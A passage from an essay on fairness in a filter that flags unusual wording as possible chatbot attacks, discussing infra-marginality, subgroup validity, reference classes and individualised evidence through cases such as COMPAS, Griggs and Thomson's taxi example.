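They also point out that FPRs depend on people who are nowhere near the threshold, a problem economists call infra-marginality. Suppose minority-style writers send 100 legitimate messages and the filter flags 20. If they then send another 100 legitimate messages with ordinary wording and none are flagged, the FPR falls from 20% to 10%, but the same 20 messages are still on hold. Worse predictions can also lower an FPR. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the rates in Broward County by lowering the AUROC of the scores for black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than random.

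In the later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) add that common fairness definitions typically lead to policies that are worse on every goal than some alternative. Randomly flagging majority-style messages to equalise the rates in the worked case has much the same defect.

The single-threshold argument doesn't defend the original filter, though, because the filter's probabilities are accurate only for all writers taken together. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this problem as one of subgroup validity, the requirement that evidence predict the outcome equally well in each group. Their remedy is to include group membership in the estimate. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. Wisconsin uses separate assessments for men and women for this reason. Similarly,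 a filter that took the writer's style into account would give rare wording a probability of 0.04% in the minority style and 0.79% otherwise, so a threshold of 0.1% would exempt the minority style.

The disparity returns at a lower threshold. In the earlier example of graded responses, rare wording justified warning the recipient whichever style the message was written in. An operator with accurate probabilities and a single threshold would therefore attach warnings to 20% of legitimate minority-style messages and 1% of legitimate majority-style ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument supports this policy, provided that warnings harm both groups equally.

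I think minority-style writers could still have a legitimate complaint, because the operator chose to measure rarity, which is better evidence about some people than about others. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a certain margin, greater accuracy for a group reduces infra-marginality for that group. Getting better evidence about minority-style messages is therefore more promising than changing the threshold. Long also holds that a procedure can be unfair if it exposes people to more risk of error than necessary. On this view, continuing to rely on rarity would be unfair if the operator could easily check links or train a better reference model. The complaint would be much weaker if no better evidence were available.

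American law draws a similar line in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most black employees. The Supreme Court found the rule illegal because it had little to do with job performance. As Corbett-Davies and Goel note, the company's motive didn't matter, and the same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

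### Treating someone as a suspect because of a class

Even accurate probabilities describe classes of messages, but an operator applies them to individuals. Long treats the fairness of this as a separate question and cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) as the classic discussion. Thomson imagines a driver who crashes at night while swerving to avoid a taxi. She couldn't see its colour, but 60% of the taxis in town belong to the Red Cab company. Red Cab is therefore probably responsible, yet it seems wrong to make the company pay on this evidence alone.

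Thomson's explanation is that the company's share of the taxis has no suitable causal connection with the accident. The share would have been 60% even if a green taxi had caused the crash, so a correct verdict based on it would be a matter of luck. By contrast, if a witness had seen a red taxi, that taxi would have caused the testimony.

Rare wording can have either kind of connection. A machine-generated string is in a message because somebody is attacking a chatbot. A dialect verb form is there because the writer speaks the dialect, and its only connection with attacks is that they also tend to have high rarity scores. Thomson's distinction would therefore support suspicion of the string but not of the verb form, even if their scores were identical. But an operator who sees only the score can't tell the two apart, so the distinction is mainly a reason to look at the message.

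Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), defends the use of generalisations. Believing a witness also depends on a generalisation about how often people can recognise colours at night. If such witnesses were right only 60% of the time, their testimony would be no more reliable than the taxi statistics. Schauer thinks we should ask whether a generalisation is sound and whether a better one is available, and he accepts that there can be reasons to avoid even some sound generalisations, especially about race. His defence offers little support for the wording-only filter, whose generalisation overstates the risk of minority-style messages tenfold.

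Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson raise a different objection in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). They discuss a New York case in which a court had to estimate how much heroin a man had smuggled on earlier trips. The court used the amounts other Nigerian couriers had carried through the same airport. But the man also belonged to many other classes, which could have given different estimates, and the statistics alone couldn't determine which class was right.

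The same happens with a single message in the worked case:

| Comparison class for a message with rare wording | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.41% |
| Minority-style writers | 0.04% |
| People who use rare wording in every legitimate message | 0.008% |

The last row assumes that attacks from such people's accounts still contain rare wording 80% of the time. All three figures can be correct. A common approach is to use the narrowest class with enough data, but that favours people with a long record, while newcomers are judged by the figure for everyone. The operator has to choose the class and should be able to justify the choice to the person it affects.

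These philosophers disagree about cases in which guilt is more likely than not. Rare wording alone doesn't make an attack that likely in the worked case, where even a flagged majority-style message has less than a 1% chance of being one. The dispute becomes relevant when an operator combines several signals, as with the earlier message that had rare wording and asked for payment to a reported account. Its 67% chance of being an attack is higher than the 60% in the taxi example. Thomson would presumably want the operator to have evidence connected with what the sender did, such as evidence that the sender controls the account, before banning them.

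### Delays and accusations

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend separating the estimate of risk from the choice of what to do about it. A 20% chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime doesn't by itself justify jail, because a court may have milder options. A filter also has milder options, and they require weaker claims about the sender.

Holding a message for a minute while another check runs can be worthwhile even if the message is probably innocent, and it doesn't imply that the sender did anything wrong. But telling the sender's bank or employer that the sender attempted fraud is an accusation. If an operator did this after every flag on a minority-style message, the accusation would be false about 2,499 times out of 2,500. A ban may do similar damage without an explicit accusation, especially if the person needs the service for work.

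Small delays can still add up to an unfair burden. Someone who sends twenty legitimate messages a day in the minority style would face about four delays a day, compared with one every five days for someone writing in the majority style. An operator who judged each delay separately would miss this difference, but could find it by counting delays per person, and then limit how many any one person faces or briefly delay everyone's messages instead.

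The wording of the notice matters too, because a rarity score can't support an accusation such as "we blocked a malicious message". "We are still checking this message" is true whoever sent it.
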